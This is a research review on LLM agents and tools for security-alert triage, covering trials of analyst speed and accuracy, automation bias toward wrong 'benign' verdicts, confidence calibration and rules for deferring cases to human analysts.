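As further evidence against rubber-stamping, Bono reports that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group, about 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. But the flagged emails always came first in the Aware group's queue, when people were still getting used to the task. The Blind group had the same order and would have made a fairer comparison, but Bono gives times only for the Aware and Control groups.

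Bono argues for letting the agent close harmless emails, since analysts mostly agree with it about them. The same results also support having analysts check a sample of those emails without seeing the agent's verdict, since the Control group caught most of the malicious ones that way.

### The Dropzone trial

*Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) tested the investigation of security alerts rather than emails. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is an industry association, and Dropzone AI, which makes the tested agent, is a corporate member that supported the project. CSA says in its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) that Dropzone had no influence on the content, and the release also quotes Dropzone's founder on how well the product did. CSA's summaries don't name the LLM that the agent used.

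In July and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC and incident response experience to work with or without the agent. Each participant investigated two simulated alerts, one about a storage bucket in Amazon's cloud and the other about failed logins to a Microsoft identity service. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the control group used standard products, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel.

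The group with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also calls them 22% to 29% more accurate, meaning percentage points, at deciding whether the alert needed further action. Its *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives their accuracy as 97% on the storage alert and 85% on the logins, against 68% and 63% for the control group. *Virtualization Review* prints 86% and 81% for the control group, which would shrink the gaps to 11 and 4 points. The magazine's figures are probably a mistake, since CSA's own figures fit its headline result.

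These are large gains, but it's hard to tell how the agent produced them. CSA lists thirteen sets of results from the trial, but none covers the agent's accuracy on its own. The participants may have investigated better with its help, or they may have copied a good answer.

CSA also argues that the agent protects against fatigue. CSA scored each investigation on seven expected steps, and from the first alert to the second the score fell by 29% without the agent and by 16% with it. But two alerts are unlikely to tire an analyst, and the second was a different problem that may have been harder to investigate fully. Among people with the agent, descriptions of the investigation grew by 7% but conclusions shrank by 14%, although the press release says that they kept up or increased the detail in their reports.

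Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although the control group was wrong about a third of the time. These ratings would not have revealed which group needed help.

### Can AI make up for missing expertise?

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied 58 people who were not professional analysts. Thirty-four people from mixed backgrounds each sorted six emails into phishing and legitimate, and 24 people who study or research cybersecurity each looked for intrusions in four samples of network traffic. Everyone did half their cases alone and half with a chatbot, which was Llama 2 7B for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic. Both models date from 2023, so the size of the gains is mostly of historical interest.

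With the chatbot, people caught 94% of phishing emails instead of 91%, and 77% of the emails they flagged as phishing were phishing, compared with 73% without it. The gain was larger on the harder task of finding intrusions in traffic, where they caught 75% instead of 59%. However, everyone did the traffic task without the chatbot first, so some of that gain may come from practice. In the email task, the order was random.

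In both tasks, people and the chatbot together had a higher F1 score than either alone, unlike in the Microsoft trial. In the traffic task, the scores were 0.77 together, 0.65 for people and 0.67 for GPT-4. But GPT-4 would score 0.67 by missing one of two intrusions in four samples, so one different answer could have reversed the comparison.

In the recorded conversations, people changed a wrong answer to match correct advice in 28 cases. In 8 they gave up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, and in 14 they kept a wrong answer although the chatbot was right. So at this stage people made more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. On the emails, the odds that someone followed the advice were nearly five times as high when the chatbot worded it firmly, which matters for how a tool should display its confidence.

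Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), also at CSIRO, built *ContextBuddy*, a related tool that picks out the information worth looking at for a given alert but gives no verdict. It learns by imitation from records of what investigators looked at in earlier cases, and isn't an LLM. The researchers had no such records from real analysts, so they trained it on simulated records.

They then asked 13 volunteers, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system, to classify twelve alerts, four in each of three conditions:

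| What participants saw | Correct | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All the information | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only ContextBuddy's selection ("one-time") | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| The selection, with the option of switching to everything ("iterative") | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

The one-time mode raised accuracy by 21.1 percentage points and cut the time by 24%. All three conditions included AI-generated explanations of the data, so the study measured the value of showing less information. The numbers are small, with participants getting 45 of 52 answers right in the one-time mode instead of 34. Seven of the eleven extra correct answers concerned a single type of difficult false alarm, which no participant recognised when all the information was on screen.

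The iterative mode lost the whole gain, possibly because it always came last, after an hour or so of unfamiliar work. Everyone also saw the same four alerts in this mode, and these may have been slightly harder, although the researchers tried to match them to the others. Participants' comments suggest a third reason. They felt they were dealing with two versions of ContextBuddy, one showing everything and one showing the selection. The two agreed on easy alerts but seemed to conflict on hard ones, and people without expertise had no good way to choose between them. An experienced analyst might use the same option well, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

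### How much carries over to a real queue?

All four experiments needed cases with known answers. This excludes many alerts that experts would disagree about, where good advice might help most. It also hides the problem that reference answers can be debatable, as they were in the real cases Moosmann and colleagues used.

Attacks were also far more common than in ordinary alert triage. They made up a fifth of the emails in the Microsoft trial and half the cases in CSIRO's study of 58 people. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, about one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack. An analyst who has closed 500 harmless alerts in a row has much less reason to keep looking than someone who finds an attack every few minutes, and might rely on a "benign" verdict even more than the Aware group did.

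The participants in these trials also didn't know the organisation they were defending. A real analyst may remember that the payroll clerk travels a lot, or know whom to ring. People without that knowledge do worse unaided, which probably makes the tools look more useful than they would be to an experienced team. But most participants were using the tools for the first time, and might have got more out of them with practice.

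Performance pay is a weak substitute for real pressure. Participants who missed an attack lost only a few dollars, and they never had to deal with a second incident while working on the first.

Microsoft and Dropzone both had a commercial interest in the outcome. That doesn't make their figures false, and Bono published the unflattering figures on wrong verdicts. But commercial interest probably affected which figure Microsoft put first, since 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute would have been as fair a headline as 6.5.

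I have the most confidence in the trials' finding that people get through more work when a reasonably accurate tool removes harmless cases from their queue, because this finding needs the fewest assumptions. There is much less evidence that AI improves a professional's own judgement.

### What working analysts ask for

The longest record of everyday use comes from eSentire, a company that runs security operations centres (SOCs) for other organisations. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. eSentire ran the trial, and CSIRO analysed the data under its own research programme.

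In CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at. In 31% of queries they asked about commands, typically by pasting one in and asking what it does. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code. Only 4% asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. The study concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions.

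That may be right, but the set-up also pushed analysts in that direction. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so they had little reason to ask it for a verdict on an alert it couldn't investigate. Use was voluntary and very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts were in the low-use group. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* points out that adoption figures don't measure the quality of investigations.

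Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued LLMs for repetitive work such as reporting, but rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. They worried less about false alarms than about missing attacks because they relied too much on an LLM.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how an LLM becomes, or fails to become, part of the routine in a security operations centre (SOC). Two doctoral students spent six months of 2025 in a multinational company's SOC and built tools with 18 of its staff. They used Mistral 7B, a small model that ran on the company's own infrastructure. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work.

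Hahn and colleagues' first query builder, which turned a plain request into a search of the logs, annoyed its users. It had learned mainly from the security vendor's generic examples, and because it couldn't read the alert being investigated, it filled its searches with generic or invented values. Analysts used it more after the students added a box for pasting in logs and the SOC's director told staff to contribute searches from their own cases. A second tool, for finding computers that had stopped reporting to the security system, stalled because the company hadn't approved letting an LLM query internal systems by itself. Analysts said the tools saved time, but the study included no controlled test of speed or accuracy.

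### An AI companion in a university SOC

The most detailed and most recent field evidence comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The team built an LLM agent for a large US university's SOC after two of them had worked there as analysts. The same two US agencies funded the work. The agent investigates an alert with read-only searches and drafts the report that the analyst would otherwise write. It ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single machine in the SOC. Six experienced student analysts used the agent on 108 real tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, and chose when to use it.

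Analysts hardly used the agent at first, running only three tickets through it in the first four weeks. It reported its findings as text, and they couldn't tell a real search result from an invented one without repeating the search. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each source it had consulted, which the text-only LLM could not have made up. Over the last four weeks, analysts used the agent on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Other changes, including to the agent's instructions, may have contributed, but the timing of the increase fits the analysts' complaints about verifying results.

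Analysts kept some or all of the agent's text in 91% of their final reports, but they kept its verdict in only 67%. Most of the disagreements concerned 40 alerts that the agent had labelled uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of these as benign, and 15 of the 26 came from one rule that detects a kind of network tunnel students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no way to look it up. Analysts also judged seven alerts benign that the agent had labelled malicious. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear mistake by the agent and the other six debatable.

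The researchers estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, based on recorded times with the agent and the analysts' own guesses of how long tickets take by hand. Two analysts' guesses were consistent with this estimate. One of them took a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent and had estimated 15 without it. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes and said the agent saved 10 minutes per ticket, but had earlier estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand. The recorded times included interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working, and analysts may have picked tickets that suited the agent.

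Nobody independently checked whether the final verdicts were right. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts and downgraded 8 of its 30 malicious ones. The agent may have been right all 38 times, since most alerts are harmless. But in Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict were much more likely to miss the attack than those who saw no verdict.

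## What do analysts do when the AI is wrong?

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice. For example, the tool labels a payroll login an attack, and the analyst disables the account of a clerk who is only travelling. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the tool didn't flag it. For example, the tool's report omits an intruder's second account, and the analyst never looks for it.

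When the AI wrongly labels an attack benign, an analyst who accepts the verdict both follows bad advice and fails to act, so nobody pursues the attack.

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. The participants in CSIRO's chatbot experiments ignored good advice more often than they gave up a right answer for bad advice. A remedy that only makes analysts more suspicious of the tool could therefore do as much harm as good.

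### Why a wrong "benign" verdict is worse

If a tool wrongly labels a harmless login an attack, an analyst loses some time investigating but finds the mistake, and the SOC can correct the tool. But if the tool labels an attack benign and the analyst agrees, the alert leaves the queue, and the SOC learns of the mistake only if the intruder sets off another alert or the damage becomes obvious. In Bono's phishing trial, 46% of analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who saw no verdict. A real SOC would have recorded those misses as correct closures.

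A security operations centre (SOC) that judges its AI tool by counting the verdicts its analysts overturn will see the false alarms but few of the missed attacks. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts disagreed outright with the AI agent seven times, each time over an alert it had labelled malicious.

The agent's one clear error among the seven was easy for a person to catch. A computer had contacted a harmless public service that reports a machine's internet address. The detection rule fired because data-stealing malware also uses such services, and the alert linked to a page about one of these programs as background. The agent treated the link as evidence about this computer, although nothing connected the malware to it. Comparing verdicts can't reveal every error. On another ticket, the agent listed a suspicious subdomain that appeared in neither the alert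 nor the agent's search results.

Better tools may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation bias errors when the automation's accuracy was consistent than when it varied. Suppose a tool labels 20% of attacks benign and analysts miss half of those, so 10% of attacks get through. A better tool labels only 5% benign, but analysts trust it more and miss 90% of those, so 4.5% get through. The SOC is safer with the second tool, but its analysts catch very few of the tool's mistakes, which will matter a great deal if the tool gets worse or an attacker learns to obtain a "benign" verdict.

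### What practitioners fear

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026, mainly about general-purpose LLMs such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The practitioners rated five risks: overreliance, invented facts, bias, declining performance over time and leaks of sensitive data. Overreliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, chiefly because it could lead to missed attacks.

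Most of the practitioners blamed overreliance on people rather than on the technology. They thought inexperienced analysts trust a tool's suggestions more than senior ones do, and that anyone tired or short of time will be tempted to accept an answer as a shortcut. They also said analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. A few admitted that they themselves didn't always check an LLM's output. One SOC manager described how the habit might form. Someone skips a review because the tool has worked well so far, nothing bad happens, and the next review is easier to skip. Eventually the LLM is making more and more of the decisions and "we are not even noticing it".

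Some practitioners also argued that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's errors. This is a problem if, as others expected, LLMs are most useful to junior staff.

Most of the practitioners wanted LLMs to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. This follows the same logic as the cost threshold for escalation. But the extra false alarms add work, and the practitioners listed heavy workloads and exhaustion among the causes of overreliance.

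Despite these worries, many participants were strongly inclined to adopt LLMs, saying they had little choice because attackers and competitors were already using them. "There's no turning back now," said one security engineer. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since everyone in it had used LLMs and had volunteered for a study about them. The ratings also record only what participants feared, and nobody measured how often they made mistakes by following an LLM.

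Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports on a larger SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63% of whom reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. According to Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. This caution seems to leave a gap, because a person will probably look at a confirmed attack anyway, while a threat that the AI classifies as minor may get no further attention.

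### Two reviewers, one source of advice

Some interviewed practitioners trust the "four-eyes principle", which requires a second person to agree before a decision takes effect. This works best if the two people tend to make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones if both have consulted the same LLM.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, looked for signs that LLM advice makes people's judgements more alike. Eleven master's students with a background in cybersecurity completed six security tasks unaided. Ten others did the same tasks with any LLM they liked, so the results aren't specific to one model.

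The students with LLMs did better on the routine tasks. When shown a legitimate message among the phishing examples, 88% of them recognised it as legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided group. The students with LLMs also agreed with each other more when ranking passwords by strength or rating security policies.

The LLM group did less well on one hard task, which asked students to match defences to threats. Those with LLMs often chose redundancy (keeping spare systems) against stealthy long-term intruders and previously unknown software flaws, although it offers little protection against either. On a related question, several of them missed the correct answer, which was to share threat intelligence with other organisations.

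With groups this small, a couple of students could account for most of these differences. The unaided group was also older, at 31 on average compared with 27. Pekaric and colleagues conclude that less resilient people are more prone to automation bias, but their data can hardly support this. On a resilience scale from 6 to 30, the LLM group's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.88, so the "high" and "low" scorers had almost the same scores. Because the students chose their own LLMs and questions, the researchers also couldn't control when the advice was wrong.

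Shared advice would be a concern even without this study. If each analyst has a 17% chance of missing an attack when working alone, two independent reviewers will both miss it about 3% of the time (0.17 × 0.17). If both first see the same wrong "benign" verdict and each one's chance of missing the attack rises to 46%, both will miss it about 21% of the time. These figures assume that their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, so both are probably too low, since a deceptive case is likely to fool both reviewers. A second reviewer adds more protection if she forms her view without seeing the tool's verdict.

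### Does time pressure make it worse?

Two experiments published in 2026 had people use AI advice under time limits. Neither tested SOC analysts, and neither used an LLM.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction on screen. Each time, half the images had a time limit. The AI, an image-recognition model the researchers had trained, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

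The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. That is about 39 of 560, if everyone completed every image. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Overall, the experts still did better with the AI than without it.

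The 7% includes all the judgements in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher. Some reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, though, because an expert who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 26% two weeks later.

A simple model shows how errors can grow without becoming more common. Rosbach and colleagues treat the final estimate as a mixture of the expert's own estimate and the AI's:

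final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

The weight an expert gives to the AI, w, runs from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). In an invented example, an expert's own estimate is 20%, which is about right, and the AI's is 45%. With w = 0.4, the final estimate is 30%. If time pressure raises w to 0.48, the final estimate is 32%. Both are on the wrong side of 25%, so each counts as one reversal, but the second is further from the truth. In the experiment, the AI had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less.

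If an analyst's estimate and the AI's are independent and equally good, averaging them is sensible. The experts went wrong by giving weight to a prediction that didn't warrant it.

It is hard to say what this means for triage, where an analyst either closes an alert or escalates it and can't be wrong by a few percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier research, in which people under time pressure relied more on automation in one study and less in another.

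The second experiment compared future army officers with civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

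The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The rates were 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text. In both cases, cadets switched about 60% as often as the public. They switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5%) than as still in testing (4.6%), and they made little distinction between AI and human advice. This is roughly how a sensible person would treat advice, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may help explain it.

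But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is good at recognising aircraft has more reason to stick with a first answer, whatever they have learned about AI. The three-year gap between the surveys is another possible explanation. Everyone worked under time pressure, so the results can't show what effect it had.

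### Judging before seeing the verdict

One possible remedy is for analysts to record their own verdict before they see the tool's. This gives the SOC an independent opinion on each case and a record of where people and the tool disagree. It may also keep analysts in practice. One interviewed analyst feared that people would lose the ability to work without an LLM, much as many can no longer read a paper map.

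If analysts assess each alert before seeing the tool's report, they lose the time that the tool was supposed to save. The analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested had about five minutes per case. At that rate, assessing 200 alerts would take almost 17 hours. A SOC could probably do this only for its most important systems or for a small sample of alerts.

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. The pathologists and cadets both answered first, and some still changed their answers when they saw the AI's. Neither experiment included people who saw the advice straight away, so neither can show whether judging first reduced errors. Bono's trial can't show this either, because the analysts with the agent saw its verdict from the start. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* reports that few studies have examined how such design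 choices affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

### Showing the evidence first

A less demanding option is to show analysts the evidence the tool has gathered and hold back its conclusion until they have read it. This adds only reading time, perhaps a minute or two for a simple alert.

CSIRO's experiment with ContextBuddy is the closest test in security of whether people do better without a verdict from the AI, but it can't show this because no version of the tool gave a verdict. Banstola and colleagues did not measure whether their agent's screenshots of its sources helped analysts catch more of its mistakes.

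Evidence chosen by the tool can leave out whatever the tool missed. If the agent never searched the log that contains the second account, an analyst who reads only the screenshots will miss that account too. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti (2025) as saying that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. One interviewed engineer observed that an LLM can give plausible reasoning for a wrong answer, in which case reading more of that reasoning could increase misplaced trust.

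### Planting known attacks

A SOC can also slip simulated attacks into the queue, some with a wrong "benign" verdict attached, and count how many its analysts catch. This provides the feedback that is normally missing when an analyst wrongly closes an alert.

Rechecking real alerts is a slow way to get that feedback. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the tool closed about 9,800, one of which was an attack. Rechecking a random 1% of those would take about eight hours at five minutes each, with a 1 in 100 chance of including the attack. Checking thirty planted cases would take two and a half hours. If the analysts caught all thirty, the SOC could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 10% of attacks like those, because analysts who missed 10% would catch all thirty only about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

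The work of preparing these tests is easy to overlook. Someone has to invent realistic cases, keep them up to date and make sure that nobody shuts down a working server in response to one. Analysts may also learn to recognise the tests, and then their results will overstate how well they perform in everyday work.

The reversed verdicts in Bono's trial were planted errors of this kind, but the trial lasted one session and didn't measure whether regular test cases make people more careful.

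Planted cases also work only if a person reviews them. If the tool automatically closes cases it labels benign, as Microsoft's phishing agent does, a SOC would have to send simulated attacks through the tool and count how many it closes.

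## When should the tool hand a case to a human?

Most systems let the tool decide the cases where its confidence is high and hand the rest to a person, which researchers call deferral. This is a compromise between letting the tool close every alert by itself, which saves the most time but means nobody sees its mistakes, and sending every alert to an analyst, which saves hardly any time. Deferral works only if the tool's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right.

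### What calibration means

A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p that the tool reports. To check it, a SOC needs a set of verdicts for which it knows the right answers. It sorts them into bands by stated confidence and compares the confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 verdicts:

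| Average stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 92% | 3 points |
| 85% | 200 | 75% | 10 points |
| 65% | 100 | 60% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its band. Here it is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or 4.6 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't make a tool useful. A tool that closed all 10,000 alerts in the earlier example with a stated confidence of 99.9% would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show which ten are attacks. For deferral, confidence must also be lower on the cases the tool gets wrong. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), which tests how well LLMs extract facts from reports about cyber threats, separates both properties from consistency, since an LLM can give the same wrong answer every time.

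Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, about 0.7% of the alerts that AIDA closed came from the attack. If AIDA had the same error rates in a SOC with only 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts, the figure would be about 0.003%. A confidence score fitted to the benchmark would greatly overstate the chance that an alert closed in that SOC came from an attack. A score fitted in a quiet month could greatly understate that chance during an attack.

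### Can an LLM report its own confidence?

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from an LLM is to ask it to include one in its answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three such methods, and with all three the stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. The paper suggests this is because an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. The scores were still useful for ranking cases.

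In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that commercial LLMs were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern is a problem for triage because difficult cases are the most important ones to hand to a human.

The most discouraging result comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which gave six frontier models a task about guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score was a better indicator of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right. This was a single, unusual task, and confidence may be more informative when an LLM reads logs.

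In Canale's SOC triage experiments of November 2026, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite could close an alert only if its stated confidence met a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 and sending the riskiest alerts to analysts regardless of confidence reduced the number of lost attacks from 17 to 11, but increased false alarms from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. The model still closed 17 alerts that showed part of an attack, each with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

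The small model that Canale trained had a more basic fault. Every training example carried a confidence of 0.9, so the model gave 0.9 for every answer, and the requirement for 0.9 blocked nothing. One version lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. A second pass through the training examples reduced this to none, but only because the verdicts improved. Canale suggests, but did not test, leaving confidence out of the training examples and calculating it separately, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, corrected against alerts with known answers.

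### Why a fluent explanation is not a measure of confidence

An LLM produces both its verdict and its explanation by generating likely text, and it can write a good argument for a wrong answer. AIDA's Strategist, for example, gave a plausible reason for calling seven harmless email logins an attack.

Readers nevertheless treat a good explanation as a sign of reliability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes experiments in which people trusted an answer less when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it sounded certain. That is reasonable if the wording reflects the LLM's real uncertainty. But longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025), whose researchers led the study, reports that people generally overestimate how accurate LLMs are.

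A smaller experiment in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In it, 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Changing the style of explanation may not help much either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

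### How much explanation do analysts want?

SOC analysts mostly want less explanation than designers offer, at least during triage. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 over three months. The interviewees had one to seven years' experience, and some judged sample explanations written by an OpenAI GPT model.

In the first minutes of an alert, interviewees looked for the suspicious address or file, a short reason for the alert and a recommended next step. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." They rarely mentioned using charts of each feature's contribution to a verdict, or the field showing the prediction's uncertainty. One SOC manager wanted to know the basis for a percentage, such as the logs or past incidents behind a 92% confidence that an email was phishing.

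Needs also varied with seniority. Several people with more than three years' experience had little use for step-by-step advice, though they thought it would help newcomers. People who hunt for hidden intruders wanted details of how the model worked. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recommend showing a brief reason first and letting analysts open more detail when they need it.

The researchers summarise the interviews in a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They drew it by coding what people said about trust, so it doesn't show how much explanation leads to the best decisions. The participants were also willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That is risky because an LLM can explain a wrong verdict as fluently as a right one.

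### A rule for deferring

Suppose that a review costs c, that analysts miss a share m of the attacks they review, and that a missed attack costs C_miss. If the probability that an alert is an attack is p, the average costs are:

Closing: p × C_miss

Deferring: c + p × m × C_miss

Deferring is cheaper when

p > c / ((1 − m) × C_miss).

Unlike the earlier escalation threshold, this one allows for analysts' mistakes and counts the cost of a review for every alert they look at. With a review cost of $20, a 10% miss rate and a cost of $10,000 per missed attack, the threshold is 20 / 9,000, or about 0.22%.

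| True probability of attack | Average cost of closing | Average cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | $21 |
| 0.22% | $22 | $22 |
| 2% | $200 | $40 |

If a tool reports 0.1% for an alert whose true probability is 2%, it closes the alert and adds $160 to the average cost. The opposite mistake, reporting 2% when the truth is 0.1%, adds only $11. Reporting 40% when the truth is 2% adds nothing, because the tool should defer either way. So the most important error to avoid is reporting a probability below the threshold when the true one is well above it.

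A 90% confidence requirement is also lax by this standard. Even with perfect calibration, it would allow the tool to close alerts with up to a 10% chance of being an attack, which is 45 times the threshold.

Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of work. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.22% of a tool's closures are attacks, a SOC would have to recheck about 1,360 randomly chosen closures and find no attacks. At five minutes each, that would take 113 hours, and the result would hold only if the people rechecking missed nothing.

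The way a tool hands over a case affects the human's miss rate, m. In Bono's phishing trial, a wrong "not malicious" verdict raised m from 17% to 46%. For an alert with a 2% chance of being an attack, that increase would raise the average cost of deferring from $54 to $112. A tool that defers because it is unsure should probably not attach a verdict.

When analysts have time for only a fixed number of reviews, the SOC can send them the alerts with the highest probabilities. That requires a good ranking, which is easier to get from an LLM than calibrated probabilities.

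Some deferral rules don't use costs. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), a classifier gives a probability for each technique an attacker might have used. The system keeps every technique whose probability is above a cut-off, which it sets using labelled alerts and a target error rate. If exactly one technique remains, the system accepts it; otherwise, an analyst decides. The labelled alerts in this example are all attacks, so the method helps identify the kind of attack rather than find the rare attack among thousands of harmless alerts.

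### Learning when to defer

A SOC seldom knows p or m for a given alert. Systems that learn to defer use past cases to estimate which new ones a person should decide. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with deferring whenever a model is uncertain. Learning to defer also accounts for how well people handle each kind of case, because there is little point in handing over a case that the reviewer will also get wrong. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their dataset uses 50 simulated fraud analysts and limits how many cases each can review, a limit they say researchers often ignore.

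Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, applied the idea to security alerts and made the system keep learning from analysts' corrections. The researchers work at CSIRO, which also paid for the study. Their system uses conventional machine learning and no LLM:

1. Four classifiers together rate an alert as critical, high, medium, low or normal.
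2. The system looks for a matching alert in a store of alerts that analysts have already judged. If it finds one, it uses the analyst's rating.
3. Otherwise, a reinforcement learning agent either accepts the classifiers' rating or defers to an analyst. It bases the choice on that rating and on how closely the alert resembles those in the store.
4. If the agent defers, the analyst's rating goes into the store and determines the agent's reward.

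The agent gets no points for accepting a rating. If it defers to a human, it loses 5 points when the classifiers were right, and when they were wrong it gains 9 points for a critical alert, 7 for high, 5 for medium, 3 for low and 1 for normal.

If we ignore the effect on later rewards, deferring a critical alert has a positive expected reward when 9e > 5(1 − e), where e is the probability that the classifiers have misrated it. This puts the threshold for e at 36%. For a normal alert, the threshold is 83%. The costs in the earlier example justified a review at a 0.22% chance of a missed attack, so these rewards suit a SOC with very little analyst time or one where a wrong rating does limited harm. Jalalvand and colleagues chose the values for illustration and say that a SOC can adjust them.

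The test of the system used two public datasets of network attacks and simulated twelve weeks of alerts at about 400 an hour. The comparison system handed a case to a human whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed.

| Critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctly by the classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Rated correctly with the fixed deferral rule | 86.4% | 60.0% |
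| Rated correctly with learned deferral | 97.7% | 100% |
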